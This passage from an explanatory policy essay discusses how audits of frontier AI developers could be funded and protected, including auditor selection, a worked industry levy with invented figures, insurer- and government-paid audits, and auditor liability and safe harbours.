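Under such a rule, a public body or an independent panel would pick the auditor and set the fee, which the developer would pay. The developer could object to an auditor with a conflict of interest or poor security. But it should have to give reasons and have only a limited number of objections, or it could reject every demanding auditor.

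The fee also needs protection, because a developer that can dispute the invoice after a harsh report can still punish the auditor. The developer could pay the panel before the audit starts, and the panel could release the money when the auditor finishes, regardless of the findings. Whoever controls the panel would then become a target for lobbying. Andrew Freedman of Fathom told CNBC that government oversight is essential, because evaluators that depend on AI companies for income may "start rubber-stamping stuff".

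### A levy worked through

A levy breaks the financial link between developer and auditor more completely, because developers pay into a fund that pays for everyone's audits. In an invented example, six developers each need four assessments a year. The 24 assessments cost $2 million each, or $48 million. Second teams re-check five of them at $1.2 million each, which adds $6 million. Choosing auditors and running the fund costs another $6 million, for a total of $60 million a year.

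The six developers earn $150 billion a year from AI between them, so a levy of 0.04% of that revenue would cover the cost.

| Developer | Annual AI revenue | Payment under a 0.04% levy | Share of revenue if all paid $10 million instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | $24 million | 0.017% |
| B | $40 billion | $16 million | 0.025% |
| C | $20 billion | $8 million | 0.05% |
| D | $15 billion | $6 million | 0.067% |
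| E | $10 billion | $4 million | 0.1% |
| F | $5 billion | $2 million | 0.2% |

Developer A pays $24 million whether its audits are favourable or unfavourable, and no auditor loses income by criticising it. Charging every developer the same amount would be simpler, but it would take about 12 times as large a share of F's revenue as of A's.

Revenue is an imperfect basis for charging developers. A seventh developer with a powerful model and no sales would pay nothing, while its four assessments would cost the others at least $8 million. Lawmakers could add a charge based on the computing power a company uses for training. They would also have to define AI revenue for companies that sell AI as one feature of a larger product, and companies would argue for narrow definitions.

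The fund would be much weaker if contributions were voluntary. Company A supplies 40% of the money, so it could threaten to leave unless the fund dropped an unwelcome auditor. If it left and the fund no longer paid for its assessments, the other five companies would need to pay about 0.056% of their revenue instead of 0.04%, and some of them might leave too. A voluntary pool could still work as a first step if members committed their money for several years and had no say over individual audits.

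A compulsory levy needs a law, and companies could lobby to keep the rate too low for thorough work. But the PCAOB is a precedent, since listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees. Those fees pay for inspections of auditors, while companies still pay for their own audits. A similar, smaller levy for AI could start by funding only the $6 million of re-checks in this example. Developers would still choose their own auditors, but the re-checks would make lenient reports riskier.

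### Insurers and taxpayers

An insurer that pays for an audit wants to know about faults before it agrees to cover them, so its interests are closer to an honest auditor's. But it has no financial interest in losses above the policy's limit, and it may keep the report secret so competitors can't use it. An insurer competing for a prestigious client may also accept a lenient audit, especially if it plans to pass most of the risk to other insurers. Insurer-paid audits therefore suit AI products with frequent, measurable losses better than they suit frontier developers.

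Public money can pay for evaluating dangers to people who are neither customers nor shareholders. The UK AI Security Institute already helps fund METR. But taxpayers would be paying to examine some of the world's richest companies, and a government may not welcome bad news about a developer's models if it uses them for defence or hopes that AI will help the economy. Evaluators can limit this conflict of interest by taking money from several governments. A levy on the companies would also spare taxpayers the cost, and a public body could still choose the auditors.

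### When auditors can be sued

Payment rules cannot protect an auditor from lawsuits. A developer may sue over a harsh report, claiming that it was false or revealed confidential information. After an accident, the victims or the developer's customers may sue over a lenient report, claiming that the auditor was careless.

American courts disagree about who can bring the second kind of claim. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court decided that a lender could not recover its losses from an accountant who was merely negligent, though it could still sue for fraud. The court worried that accountants could otherwise owe unlimited sums to any number of strangers. Many other states allow claims from a limited group of people who the auditor knew would rely on its report. A carmaker that wants to rely on an audit of the model its assistant runs on should therefore ask the auditor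 to name it as an intended reader.

Liability for careless work gives auditors a reason to be careful, but too much drives them away from the systems that most need checking. Suppose, with invented figures, that an audit earns $300,000 in profit before insurance and carries a 1% chance of a $50 million claim. An insurer would charge at least $500,000 to cover that risk, so the auditor would lose money by accepting the job. If an auditor with $5 million in assets did the job uninsured, one successful claim would bankrupt it and leave the victims with at most a tenth of what they were owed.

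Brundage and colleagues' proposed safe harbour would reduce this risk for auditors who follow established practice. One version would cap an auditor's liability for honest mistakes at, say, $10 million. Insurance would then cost about $100,000 before the insurer's expenses, and the audit would be worth doing. The cap should not apply to fraud or recklessness, and the developer should remain liable for the other $40 million, since it built the system and earns most of the profit from it.

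Testers who work without a contract need a different protection. In March 2024 more than 200 researchers asked AI companies for a safe harbour because they feared account bans or legal action if they probed models without permission, according to ReadWrite's *200 AI researchers urge OpenAI, Google, Meta to allow safety checks*. A company can grant that protection by changing its terms of use. Limiting accident victims' claims against an auditor requires a law, because the company can't waive those claims on the victims' behalf.

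Such a law would have to define established practice in a field that has little of it. It could start with duties that don't depend on settled science, such as keeping the evidence, disclosing who paid, and stating what the developer refused to show. An auditor that hid a gap in its access would then lose the protection, so it would have a reason to resist if the developer wanted the gap left out of the report.
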